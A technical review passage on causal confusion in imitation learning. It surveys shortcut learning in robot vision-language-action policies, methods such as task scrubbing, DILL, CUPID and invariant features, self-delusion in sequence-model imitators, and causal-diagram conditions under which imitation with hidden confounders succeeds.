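In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a red block. In all the demonstrations, the block was on the left or right of the table. When the block was in the middle, CIVIL almost always succeeded after 120 demonstrations, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. On the left and right, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%.

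However, the middle of the table may not have been new to CIVIL's image network. For this task, Dai and colleagues also collected an equal amount of "play data", which are images of randomly arranged scenes labelled with the block's true position but without demonstrated actions. Part of CIVIL's advantage may come from these labels, which plain cloning could not use.

A user study accounted for the time people need to give the extra information. Ten people taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, each person gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with tags and spoken instructions. Dai and colleagues pooled the demonstrations and trained each method on seven minutes' worth. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of the tests and plain cloning in about 40%. The cloned policy failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests, even though the cup always started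 in the same place. The objects scattered around the cup may have misled the policy, but its 15 demonstrations may also have been too few to learn a reliable grasp.

The method depends on the teacher giving a complete account. If a teacher steers around a vase without mentioning it, the program blacks out the vase, and the policy has to learn the detour from images that don't show the reason for it.

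### Features that work in every environment

A third approach compares demonstrations or rewards from several environments, such as different kitchens. If the expert responds only to the cup, the link between cup and action should be the same in all of them, whereas the link between bowl and action can change. The method therefore looks for features φ(x) of the image x that satisfy

pₑ(a | φ(x)) = pₑ′(a | φ(x)) for every pair of environments e and e′,

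where a is the expert's action. In reinforcement learning, the same condition applies to the reward and the next state. Ignoring the image altogether can also satisfy it, so the method chooses the features that predict best among those that qualify.

Suppose the robot must reach left or right, depending on where the cup is. Its cup detector is correct 90% of the time, and people usually put the bowl on the same side as the cup. The table shows how often each rule agrees with the expert.

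| Rule | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach to the side of the detected cup | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Reach to the side of the bowl | 99% | 85% | 92% |

A policy cloned from the combined data would rely on the bowl rather than the cup. But the bowl's link with the action differs between the two kitchens while the cup's stays the same, so comparing the kitchens is enough to rule out the bowl as a cause.

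Suppose the bowl is on the correct side 99% of the time in both kitchens, which differ only in wall colour. Both rules satisfy the condition, and the method chooses the one based on the bowl because it is more accurate. Adding one kitchen with the bowl somewhere else could change this, but adding a hundred with the bowl in its usual place wouldn't. The environments must vary the nuisance variable, and an engineer who doesn't know what that variable is can't easily check whether they do.

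*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) develops this approach for reinforcement learning. In a block MDP, all environments share hidden states, rewards and rules for how states change, but produce different observations from those states. The paper's main assumptions are that each observation reveals the hidden state completely, that the parts of an observation influence each other only from one time step to the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable.

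Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the variables that influence the reward, directly or through later states, are sufficient in every environment. The indirect influences matter because an agent has to plan ahead. In CartPole, the position of the cart and the angle of the pole determine the present reward, but the agent also needs their velocities to predict later rewards. When the variables are known, their relationships are linear and the environments are suitable, a statistical procedure can find the right set with high probability. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it can't be applied to pixels.

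For images, Zhang and colleagues trained one encoder for what the environments share and another for what is specific to each. They penalised shared features that reveal which environment an image came from, using an adversary as Wen and colleagues did against copying. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on Cheetah Run, a task with a simulated two-legged running robot, by changing the background colour. A model trained with two colours predicted the robot's movements against new colours better than one trained with a single colour, which had no way to separate the robot from its background.

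They also trained an agent to swing up a pole, and gave it a copy of the state multiplied by 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. They added a little noise to the true state, which encouraged the agent to rely on the copy. In the test, the multiplier was 3. Their agent's performance fell less than that of an agent trained in the ordinary way on both environments. These tests are small, and they chose training environments that varied exactly the nuisance variable that would change in the test.

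*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) applies the same principle to a learner that has only recordings and cannot observe rewards, act or question the expert. This suits medicine, where testing a half-trained policy on patients would be unacceptable. The method learns features shared across environments and features specific to each one, and reduces the information the two sets share. A further term discourages actions that lead to observations unlike the expert's.

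Bica and colleagues require that the learner observe everything the expert acts on, and that the training environments result from interventions on the nuisance variables but not on the causes. The causes must also have the same distribution in every environment. Two hospitals with different treatment habits and equally ill patients could meet these conditions if the habits affect only what the records contain. If one hospital admits sicker patients, removing information about the hospital from the features may also remove information about how ill the patient is.

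### What a robust agent must have learned

All these methods assume that a policy needs the causes in order to be robust. Richens and Everitt prove a version of this claim without assuming anything about the agent's design or training. They consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift is a local intervention or a random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or adding 3 to it. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain.

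The theorem mainly assumes that the decision does not influence the parts of the environment on which the utility depends, and that the best policy changes under at least some changes to the environment. If the agent then makes the best decision under every shift, its policies determine the complete causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. This holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities happen to balance exactly. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, its policies still determine an approximate model, though it may lack weak causal links. When the agent's loss of utility is small, the model's error grows in proportion to that loss.

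The two switches show how decisions can reveal causes. An agent bets on whether Y is on, without seeing either switch, and wins a point for a correct bet. With probability p someone turns X on by hand, and otherwise someone turns Y off. If X influences Y, then Y is on with probability 0.8p, so the best bet changes from "off" to "on" when p passes 0.625. If X does not influence Y, the probability is 0.5p, and "on" is never the better bet. An observer who varies p and watches where the agent changes its bet can therefore work out the effect of X on Y, which they could not do from passive recordings of the switches. The proof uses the same idea for larger diagrams.

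Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model. The agent need not store that information as a diagram or reason with it. Like de Haan and colleagues' theorem, this theorem requires success under *all* interventions of the kind it considers, far more than the experiments in this section tested.

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of the agents discussed so far, since a car's braking changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a related result for agents that pursue many different goals. It also shows that an optimal agent concerned only with the immediate outcome need not learn how its actions change the world.

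The theorem also does not provide a way to learn the causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent for good performance in many environments gives it an incentive to learn one, but that the incentive has no effect if several models fit the training data equally well.

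## Robot arms that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

Robotics seems to have plenty of varied environments, which can expose a nuisance variable. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, pools more than a million episodes from laboratories with different robots, rooms and cameras. Engineers use it to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models start from a network pretrained on images and text.

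Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently went for a coke can. The test ran in SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces the settings of two of the pooled datasets, Bridge and RT-1. Bridge contains the spoon task, but only RT-1 contains the coke can task. Xing and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned to choose a task from features such as viewpoint, background and texture, and so could ignore the instruction.

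### A collection of fragments

Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the pooled datasets. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one dataset, and most datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. The first frames of the episodes also formed separate clusters by dataset, whereas large collections of ordinary photographs overlapped. They call this lack of overlap fragmentation.

Some individual datasets are also fragmented. In CMU Stretch, each scene has its own tasks. In a dataset from Berkeley, human activity changed the background at about the same times as the task changed. Fragmentation isn't always harmful. In the Language Table dataset, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it doesn't indicate what the robot should do.

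A short calculation shows how strongly a fragmented collection ties the viewpoint to the task. Let u be something that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and v something that doesn't, such as the viewpoint. The entropy H(u), in bits, measures how uncertain u is: two equally likely positions make one bit, four make two. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. Xing and colleagues normalise it as

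Ī = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 if the variables are independent and 1 if each determines the other. They assume two datasets of equal size that share no positions or viewpoints, with u and v independent within each dataset.

1. Identifying a position in the pooled data takes one bit for the dataset, plus the bits needed to find the position within it. So H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2, and likewise for v.
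2. The viewpoint reveals the dataset and nothing more about the position, so I(u, v) = 1.
3. Writing C for the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂), the denominator is 2 + C/2. Therefore Ī = 4/(C + 4).

With one viewpoint and one position per dataset, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the policy can infer the position from the camera angle alone. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions per dataset, each entropy is two bits, C is 8, and Ī falls to 1/3.

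In the second case, the viewpoint still identifies the dataset perfectly, and the mutual information is still one bit. But because the data is more diverse, the viewpoint only narrows eight possible positions to four, so the policy has to learn to use other information to choose among them.

Removing the correlation between viewpoint and task requires datasets that share viewpoints or tasks. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on Ī that falls as the datasets share more of them, but their proof works only if the shared viewpoints or tasks are equally common in both datasets. Suppose one laboratory uses a left-hand camera in 99% of its episodes and picks up cups in 99%, while another uses a right-hand camera and opens drawers just as often. Every camera position and task occurs in both datasets, so the bound gives a correlation of zero. The true value of Ī is 0.86, so a few episodes with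 the other camera or task are not enough to remove the correlation.

### Why the image can displace the instruction

The instruction identifies the task as well as the viewpoint does, so a policy could in principle learn from either. *APT* (2026) gives a reason why training doesn't favour the instruction. If x is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then reading the instruction can lower the best achievable training loss by at most

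I(a; ℓ | x) ≤ H(ℓ | x),

the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If each image leaves two possible instructions and one of them is right 99% of the time, this is 0.08 bits. Ignoring the instruction costs almost nothing, and the paper argues that training drifts towards the simpler policy that does so.

Xing and colleagues add that the pooled datasets differ more in appearance than in the wording of their instructions. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its input and the action. Doubling the distance between two datasets' viewpoints doubles the viewpoint's covariance with the action, so the model learns to rely on the viewpoint faster. Large networks might behave the same way, and the coke can example is consistent with this hypothesis.

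Tests on familiar scenes can miss this fault. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received the instruction, even during training, succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions.

### Swapping the viewpoints

A crossed test pairs cues and tasks in combinations that did not appear in training. For example, the robot is asked to do a task with the camera on the right when it has only seen that task with the camera on the left.

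Xing and colleagues built such tests in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with a single robot arm. In every task, the arm must put a bowl on a red plate, and the instruction specifies where the bowl is, for example in the top drawer. The two training datasets each had their own range of camera viewpoints and their own set of bowl positions. In the crossed tests, human raters scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly carried out the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

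Xing and colleagues tested three policies: a diffusion policy without language input, a small vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and π0, a larger one that its developers had pretrained on extensive robot data. Widening the range of viewpoints within each dataset, or moving the two datasets' ranges closer together, reduced the shortcut in all three. Adding bowl positions to each dataset helped the two models that receive instructions, but not the diffusion policy. The shortcut usually disappeared before the robot began to succeed at the correct task. The team chose the viewpoints to find the range where behaviour changes, so the experiments establish the direction of these effects but not how common the fault is in practice.

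Adding viewpoints can also make things worse, even though it makes the dataset look more diverse. In one experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own, and MiniVLA's success in crossed tests fell to zero. The formula accounts for this, since Ī rises from 0.46 when ten tasks are divided evenly between two fixed viewpoints to 1 when each task has its own.

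### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues found the same fault on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed from the left, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When the team swapped the viewpoints, the robot often fetched the wrong bag.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, to connect the datasets. The second used an image-generating model to redraw every frame from the other camera's viewpoint, with no new demonstrations.

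| Training data | Shortcut score | Success in crossed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original two datasets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The bridge only makes the viewpoint less predictive of the task; it never shows the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. If the third object makes up half of each dataset, Ī falls from 1 to 0.4, and in half of the demonstrations the viewpoint indicates the wrong task or no task. Each condition had only ten trials, so the difference between the two remedies comes from a few attempts. The bridge also added training data, and Xing and colleagues report no control with the same number of extra demonstrations from one side.

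In a related experiment, the researchers cut objects out of the images and swapped them between scenes, so that a banana no longer always appeared with a yellow tablecloth. This lowered the shortcut score on the real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25. They haven't shown that any of these methods works on the full collection, and they don't know which cues the policies trained on it use.

### Models that learn different rules from the same data

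Different models trained on the same demonstrations take the shortcut to very different degrees, so the data can't be the whole explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the LIBERO test with two tasks, three distances between the viewpoints and seven models. They counted an attempt as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong task's bowl position than to the right one's.

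At the largest distance, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of crossed tests and its successor π0.5 in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took it but succeeded in only 10% of crossed tests, so it usually failed in some other way. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language network with others, performance generally got worse. One replacement, Qwen2.5-VL, scored best of the compared networks on general benchmarks, but the resulting policy often took the shortcut.

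Pretraining on robot data matters too. In a second simulator, SmolVLA again never took the shortcut, whereas a version whose movement-generating part started from random weights took it every time. But such pretraining isn't sufficient, since π0 and π0.5 also had it. Xing and colleagues had cited π0.5 as a model whose developers largely avoided fragmented data collection in favour of carefully controlled data, but this evidently didn't prevent it from learning a new correlation in the fine-tuning data.

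To find where the shortcut arises, Gerigk and colleagues looked at the numbers inside the network from which it computes the movement. They averaged these numbers over the starting frames for each familiar pairing of task and viewpoint. In a crossed test, one average shares the instruction and the other shares the visual cue. The action margin compares the distances to the two:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

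where h is the network's internal state in the crossed test. If h lies three units from the task average and one unit from the cue average, and the averages are four units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means that the network is in a state more like the one for the wrong task. Across the 21 combinations of model and viewpoint distance, the margin ranked the models much as their shortcut rates did (a rank correlation of 0.83). Computing it requires no robot trials, but does require knowing which cue to cross.

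Attention knockout tests how each input affects the margin. It blocks the movement-generating part of the network from using one source, such as the image or the instruction, at a single layer, and measures the change in the margin. In the three models examined, the image pushed the internal state towards the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in the later layers. In the models prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

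### Task scrubbing

Their remedy, task scrubbing, uses an adversary like the one against copycat policies, but the information to hide is the task. A small classifier tries to identify the task from the image features alone. The complete loss is

L = L_action + w · L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error. A reversed gradient makes the image-processing part increase this error while the classifier learns to reduce it.

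The table gives results for the largest viewpoint distance, in per cent, before and after scrubbing. Each is an average over three random seeds.

| Model | Success, crossed tests | Shortcut rate | Success, familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 ± 1 → 73 ± 3 | 0 ± 0 → 0 ± 0 | 62 ± 3 → 74 ± 4 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 4 ± 6 → 64 ± 9 | 45 ± 26 → 0 ± 0 | 37 ± 4 → 66 ± 3 |
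| MiniVLA | 0 ± 1 → 26 ± 13 | 100 ± 1 → 0 ± 0 | 50 ± 5 → 44 ± 5 |
| π0 | 0 ± 0 → 48 ± 17 | 99 ± 1 → 0 ± 0 | 70 ± 9 → 69 ± 7 |
| π0.5 | 0 ± 0 → 28 ± 25 | 100 ± 0 → 28 ± 46 | 66 ± 4 → 45 ± 4 |

The averages for π0.5 combine training runs with different results. Scrubbing worked in two runs, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. The model also became worse at the pairings it had seen in training.

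A real two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or the right target. During training, cup colour and a blue towel in the background both revealed the task. The SmolVLA version with the older network took the shortcut in every crossed test before scrubbing and succeeded in every one after it. Gerigk and colleagues trained only one policy per condition in this experiment and ran twenty trials for each pairing.

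The cue remains in the image features after scrubbing, since a newly trained classifier could still identify the task from them. Gerigk and colleagues think the features keep changing during scrubbing, so the policy can't rely on them and learns to use the more stable instruction instead. As evidence, they show that the instruction's share of influence on the network's internal state rises sharply during scrubbing.

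In a control experiment, Gerigk and colleagues penalised the policy directly for attending to the image, which raised the instruction's share above 90% in every model they evaluated. π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed tests and π0.5 in 79%. This complicates the explanation above, because a large share for the instruction doesn't guarantee that the robot will carry it out.

Applying the method more widely raises other problems. All the experiments used two tasks, each paired with its own cue, and scrubbing needs a task label for every demonstration. In a kitchen with many tasks, some of what the image reveals about the task is legitimate, since a robot can't open a drawer that isn't there. The weight w also ranged from 0.175 to 12 across models and settings. Gerigk and colleagues chose it by its effect on crossed tests, using one seed, so their results partly reflect tuning on the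 kind of test they report. An engineer who doesn't know the cue couldn't build that test and doesn't yet have a reliable way to set w from familiar pairings alone.

### When a word triggers the movement

Policies that rely more on the instruction can also learn a shortcut from it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies trained on scenes in which the red object was always at the bottom. They learned to move down in response to the word "red", even when the red object was later placed at the top. Sometimes the robot stalled, apparently because the learned movement and the visual evidence cancelled out.

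*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima et al., 2026) reports similar behaviour with verbs. A familiar noun can trigger the operation it accompanied in training, even when the instruction specifies a different one. The paper warns that more demonstrations of the same kind can raise the success rate without removing such shortcuts.

According to *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), an instruction influences the robot's movement in two ways. It helps the network locate the named object in the image, and it directly triggers a familiar trajectory. Strengthening the instruction as a whole strengthens both effects, which doesn't necessarily help the robot reach an object that has moved. The paper's method amplifies the first effect and suppresses the second.

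In Gerigk and colleagues' crossed tests, each instruction always refers to the same place, such as the left-hand target, so a policy that had only memorised one movement per instruction could pass. Ruling this out would require moving the objects as well as swapping the cues.

### Training on what stays the same

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, DILL, that deals with the visual cue before the robot policy learns its task. DILL first trains two video encoders on altered recordings. One learns to give similar outputs for the same clip under different viewpoints, backgrounds or image quality. The other does so for different clips that share the same alteration. A further training term discourages the two encoders from carrying the same information. The policy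 then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few frames and uses that prediction to choose the robot's movements.

In a crossed LIBERO test, the ordinary policy never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73, while DILL succeeded in 58% of attempts and scored 0.05. Kim and colleagues also trained a version on the same altered recordings that predicted the future with an ordinary video encoder. It never succeeded and scored 0.65, so neither the additional data nor predicting the future was enough.

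The real-robot results cast more doubt on the lookahead. The ordinary policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of crossed tests and DILL in 80.2%. A version that learned from the encoder's output for the present scene, without prediction, reached 83.3%. Both DILL and this version avoided the shortcut, evidently because their encoder ignores appearance. Prediction may help with other disturbances, such as shadows and clutter, where DILL scored about five percentage points higher, though the spreads overlap.

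DILL also did well on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, background or image noise without crossing cues and tasks. It succeeded in 69.1% of attempts on average, compared with 57.7% for the best outside model, but that model did much better in undisturbed scenes (95.3% against 81.6%). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing appearance can discard useful information, because the same background may be irrelevant in one task and important in another. The engineer also has to decide beforehand which changes the encoder should ignore. Viewpoint was one of these, so the crossed tests used a kind of cue that the encoder had already learned to disregard.

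### Showing the policy where to look

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, by Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), extends the idea behind gaze maps and object markers to large robot models. People mark the relevant regions in recordings of many tasks, and a small network learns to predict masks of these regions from an image and an instruction. During fine-tuning, an extra loss pulls the policy's attention towards the masked regions. If this would interfere with learning the movements, the program removes the conflicting part of the update. The robot doesn't need the masks after training.

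Sun and colleagues tested π0.5 on eight simulated tasks, with and without irrelevant objects scattered on the table. The masks raised the average success rate from 41% to 71% with the added objects and from 83% to 88% without them. On five real-world tasks, such as assembling a lamp or putting away a garment, the success rate in altered scenes rose from 27% to 53%.

These are not crossed tests, so a policy may fail in a cluttered scene because it has never seen the objects, even if it learned no false link between scene and task. The masks would also do little against the viewpoint shortcut, since they keep the robot and the target object visible, and both look different from the left and the right. The failure of Gerigk and colleagues' attention penalty is another reason for caution, although the penalty controlled how much the policy attended to the image, while the masks control where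 in the image it attends.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

CUPID leaves the network and the training loss alone and selects the data. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects the robot's success, as follows:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let it act a number of times, and score each attempt +1 for success and −1 for failure.
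3. For every action in these attempts, estimate how much each demonstration made the policy more likely to choose it. This uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one training example slightly more weight, without retraining.
4. Multiply these estimates by the scores and average them. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in failed attempts get low values.
5. Remove the lowest-ranked demonstrations, or add the highest-ranked from a new batch, and train again.

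On the simulated RoboMimic benchmark, policies trained in this way on less than a third of the data matched the best diffusion policies. Agia and colleagues also report that the method isolated spurious correlations in experiments with a real robot. The method needs no labels for the nuisance variable, an advantage over scrubbing and over DILL's list of alterations.

Selecting demonstrations requires attempts in which the shortcut causes failures. If the robot acts only from familiar viewpoints, the shortcut leads to success, and the demonstrations that teach it look useful. Selection also cannot supply a combination that nobody recorded. If the tissue bag was filmed only from the left and the snack bag only from the right, bag and viewpoint are perfectly correlated in every subset that includes both bags, so somebody has to record at least one of the bags from the other side.

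## Experts who know something the imitator cannot see

The images in the robot experiments showed both the object and the misleading viewpoint, so a policy could learn from new recordings which of the two mattered. New recordings of the same kind can't do this when the reason for the expert's action is missing from the imitator's input. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film motorway traffic from above. The footage shows where the cars are and how fast they move, but not the tail lights, which drivers also respond to. Choosing which of its inputs the imitator uses can't supply the missing information about the tail lights.

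An imitator can sometimes work out a hidden fact from the consequences of its own actions. Ortega and colleagues explain why ordinary training on recordings can teach the imitator to draw the wrong conclusion.

### Two levers

Suppose one of two levers pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better lever is on the left in half of the sessions and on the right in the rest. The expert knows which lever is better and always pulls it. The recordings contain the pulls and payouts, but not what the expert knew.

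A sequence model, which predicts the next item from all the previous ones, learns from these recordings that the first pull is equally likely to be left or right and that every later pull repeats the first. Both are true of the expert, and the model predicts every pull after the first perfectly.

Now the model has to act, and it happens to pull left. It then predicts that an expert who has just pulled left would pull left again. Losses don't change this prediction, because the expert also lost now and then and never switched. The model therefore keeps pulling the lever it chose first. It earns 0.9 per pull in half of the sessions and 0.1 in the other half, an average of 0.5, the same as pulling at random.

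The model goes wrong by treating its own pull as evidence. The expert's pull reveals the good lever because the expert's knowledge caused it, whereas the model's pull came from a random draw. The right calculation treats the model's pull as an intervention and learns only from the payout. After one loss on the left lever,

P(left is good | do(left), loss) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

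The expert would therefore pull the right lever next with probability 0.9, and a model that follows this prediction will probably switch. Further payouts correct its remaining mistakes, so its average approaches 0.9. The faulty calculation differs only in multiplying each term by the probability that the expert would have pulled the left lever. This factor is one if the left lever is good and zero if it isn't, so it overrides any number of losses.

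Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. Hiding the previous action, as in the MountainCar experiments, would not fix it, because a player can't learn from wins and losses without knowing which lever produced them.

They also simulated a game with five levers and a less reliable expert, who chose the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best lever paid out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. When the imitator counted its own pulls as evidence of which lever was best, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs of twenty pulls. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best lever in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic. If the imitator counts its own pulls as evidence, pulling a lever multiplies that lever's odds against any other by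 0.6/0.1 = 6, while a loss divides them by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a losing pull still doubles the odds.

The same reasoning applies to language models, with words in place of pulls. Text on the internet comes from writers who mostly knew things they didn't write down. A model trained to continue such text can treat a sentence it has just made up as evidence that the writer had a reason to write it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps claiming to serve cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation reveals the hidden facts clearly, and large when the conversation is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

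### A better expert can make a worse imitator

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied when this error leads to permanent failure. They used five levers, varied how often the expert and the feedback were wrong, and ran each imitator for 2,000 steps. The imitators computed their probabilities exactly, so poor training could not explain the results.

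The imitator that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information. The other imitator matched the expert in some settings and failed completely in others, with a sharp boundary between them. In one of the failures, it repeated its first choice throughout and was right in a fifth of the runs, no better than chance. This second imitator succeeded over a wider range of feedback quality when the expert made more mistakes.

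The two-lever example shows why. If the expert pulls the good lever 95% of the time, each pull by the imitator multiplies its odds that the lever it pulled is the good one by 19. A loss divides those odds by nine, so a losing pull still roughly doubles them. If the expert is right only 80% of the time, a pull multiplies the odds by four, and a losing pull cuts them by more than half. For an imitator that draws its pulls from its own predictions, the effects of pulls and payouts balance on average when the expert errs in one pull out of ten, the same rate at which payouts mislead. The imitator can get stuck on the wrong lever if the expert errs less often than this, but losses eventually move it off that lever if the expert errs more often.

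If the expert labels the situations that the imitator itself reaches, as in DAgger, training removes the error without any explicit causal calculation. Suppose the imitator pulls left at random and loses. This happens nine times as often when the right lever is the good one, so in 90% of these cases the expert's label is "right". A network trained on these labels learns the probability that the do-operator gave above. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar scheme to correct self-delusion rather than distribution shift.

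Recordings can't replace the expert in this scheme. If the imitator pulls a different lever from the one in the recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the imitator's pull doesn't help, because it may come from a session in which the other lever was good. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

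Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result about the average gap between expert and imitator in a very long episode. They mainly consider a hidden fact that stays the same throughout the episode. With interactive training, the gap is at most εH, where ε is the error that remains after a long history and H limits how much reward the expert loses in recovering from any single mistake. The gap can shrink to zero if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact, the policy class can use it, and mistakes are recoverable. The bound for cloning adds up all the errors from the start of the episode, and in some problems the actual gap is about that large.

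Methods such as GAIL have a similar guarantee, though they interact only with the environment and don't ask the expert questions. Swamy and colleagues call interaction necessary for preventing latching, and they doubt that purely offline remedies for copycat behaviour can have strong guarantees. Their proof shows that offline training fails on some problems, but not that the driving improvements from keyframe weighting or residual prediction were illusory.

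They also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. The HalfCheetah imitator saw whether it was above or below the target, and the Ant imitator learned the target after 200 steps. Giving a cloned policy the last five time steps lowered its reward in both tasks. DAgger did not decline sharply, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it, though lower prediction error is weaker evidence than a higher reward would have been.

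### When a causal diagram permits imitation

Some recordings are sufficient even though they omit something the expert used. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give a test for a single decision, based on a causal diagram of the expert, the environment and an outcome that the imitator can't observe:

1. Delete the arrows that leave the expert's action.
2. Look for a set of the imitator's inputs that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome.
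3. If such a set exists, copy how often the expert takes each action for each value of those inputs.

The remaining paths represent ways the expert's choice reflects other causes of the outcome. If the imitator's inputs block all of these paths, then matching how often the expert takes each action given those inputs produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert. If no set of available inputs blocks them all, the diagram alone can't guarantee that imitation will succeed.

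The motorway example fails the test when the tail light influences both the driver's action and the outcome, because the path action ← light → outcome remains open and the drone footage contains nothing that could block it. If the light influences only the action, the diagram passes. This would be the case if the driver sometimes eased off out of habit at a light that made no difference to the journey. The imitator can't predict when the driver will ease off, but it can ease off equally often in the same traffic. That is enough because the outcome depends only on the action and the recorded traffic.

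Zhang and colleagues show how badly imitation can go in the failing diagram. Suppose the traffic and the light are each a fair coin flip, and the correct action is 1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. The expert sees both and is always right. The imitator sees only the traffic, and whatever the traffic is, the expert chooses each action half the time. An imitator that matches these frequencies perfectly is right half the time, and no other rule based on the traffic alone does better.

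The test can also require an imitator to ignore something it can see. In another experiment based on the motorway recordings, the imitator observed the car in front and whether a car on the left was braking. The hidden tail light affected both the driver and the car on the left, and hidden weather affected both that car's braking and the outcome. The left car's braking was therefore a collider, a variable with two separate causes. If the left car brakes when the tail light is off, bad weather becomes a more likely explanation. Conditioning on the left car's braking therefore links the tail light to the weather, and through them the driver's action to the outcome.

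An imitator that ignored the car on the left reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.0018. Ordinary cloning with both inputs gave a difference of 0.29. As with the dashboard light, the extra input made the policy worse, but here the input did not reflect the driver's previous action.

Imitation may still be possible when a problem fails the test. Failure means that there is some environment with the same diagram in which no imitator could succeed, but the probabilities in the recordings may rule that environment out. Zhang and colleagues provide an algorithm for such cases. It looks for an observed variable that carries all of the action's influence on the outcome, then searches for a policy that gives this variable the same distribution as in the recordings. Both the test and the algorithm need a correct diagram, which an engineer usually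 has to draw from knowledge of the task.

### From one decision to a thousand

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and earlier ones change the conditions for later ones. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the test to sequences by starting with the last action and working backwards. For long tasks, the calculation becomes infeasible and the policy needs too many inputs.

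*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, published in July 2026, replaces the full history with a fixed-length sliding window. The approximation is correct if influences last for a limited time and the causal diagram has the same structure at every step.

In its main example, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the imitator has only a compass that a hidden wind disturbs. The wind also makes the goal easier or harder to reach. The compass is therefore a collider, like the car on the left, and the method leaves it out. An imitator that uses the compass can learn that the expert turns right when the needle points east, then walk into a wall when the wind changes.

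Removing the compass doesn't reveal the robot's orientation, so the full condition for imitation still fails. The method relies on the robot's position, joint angles and velocities to provide enough information for an approximate solution. Choosing the inputs doesn't prevent small errors from accumulating. Cloning with the selected inputs achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% with a humanoid robot in a medium maze. A version of GAIL with the same inputs achieved 85%, 13% and 0%, respectively.

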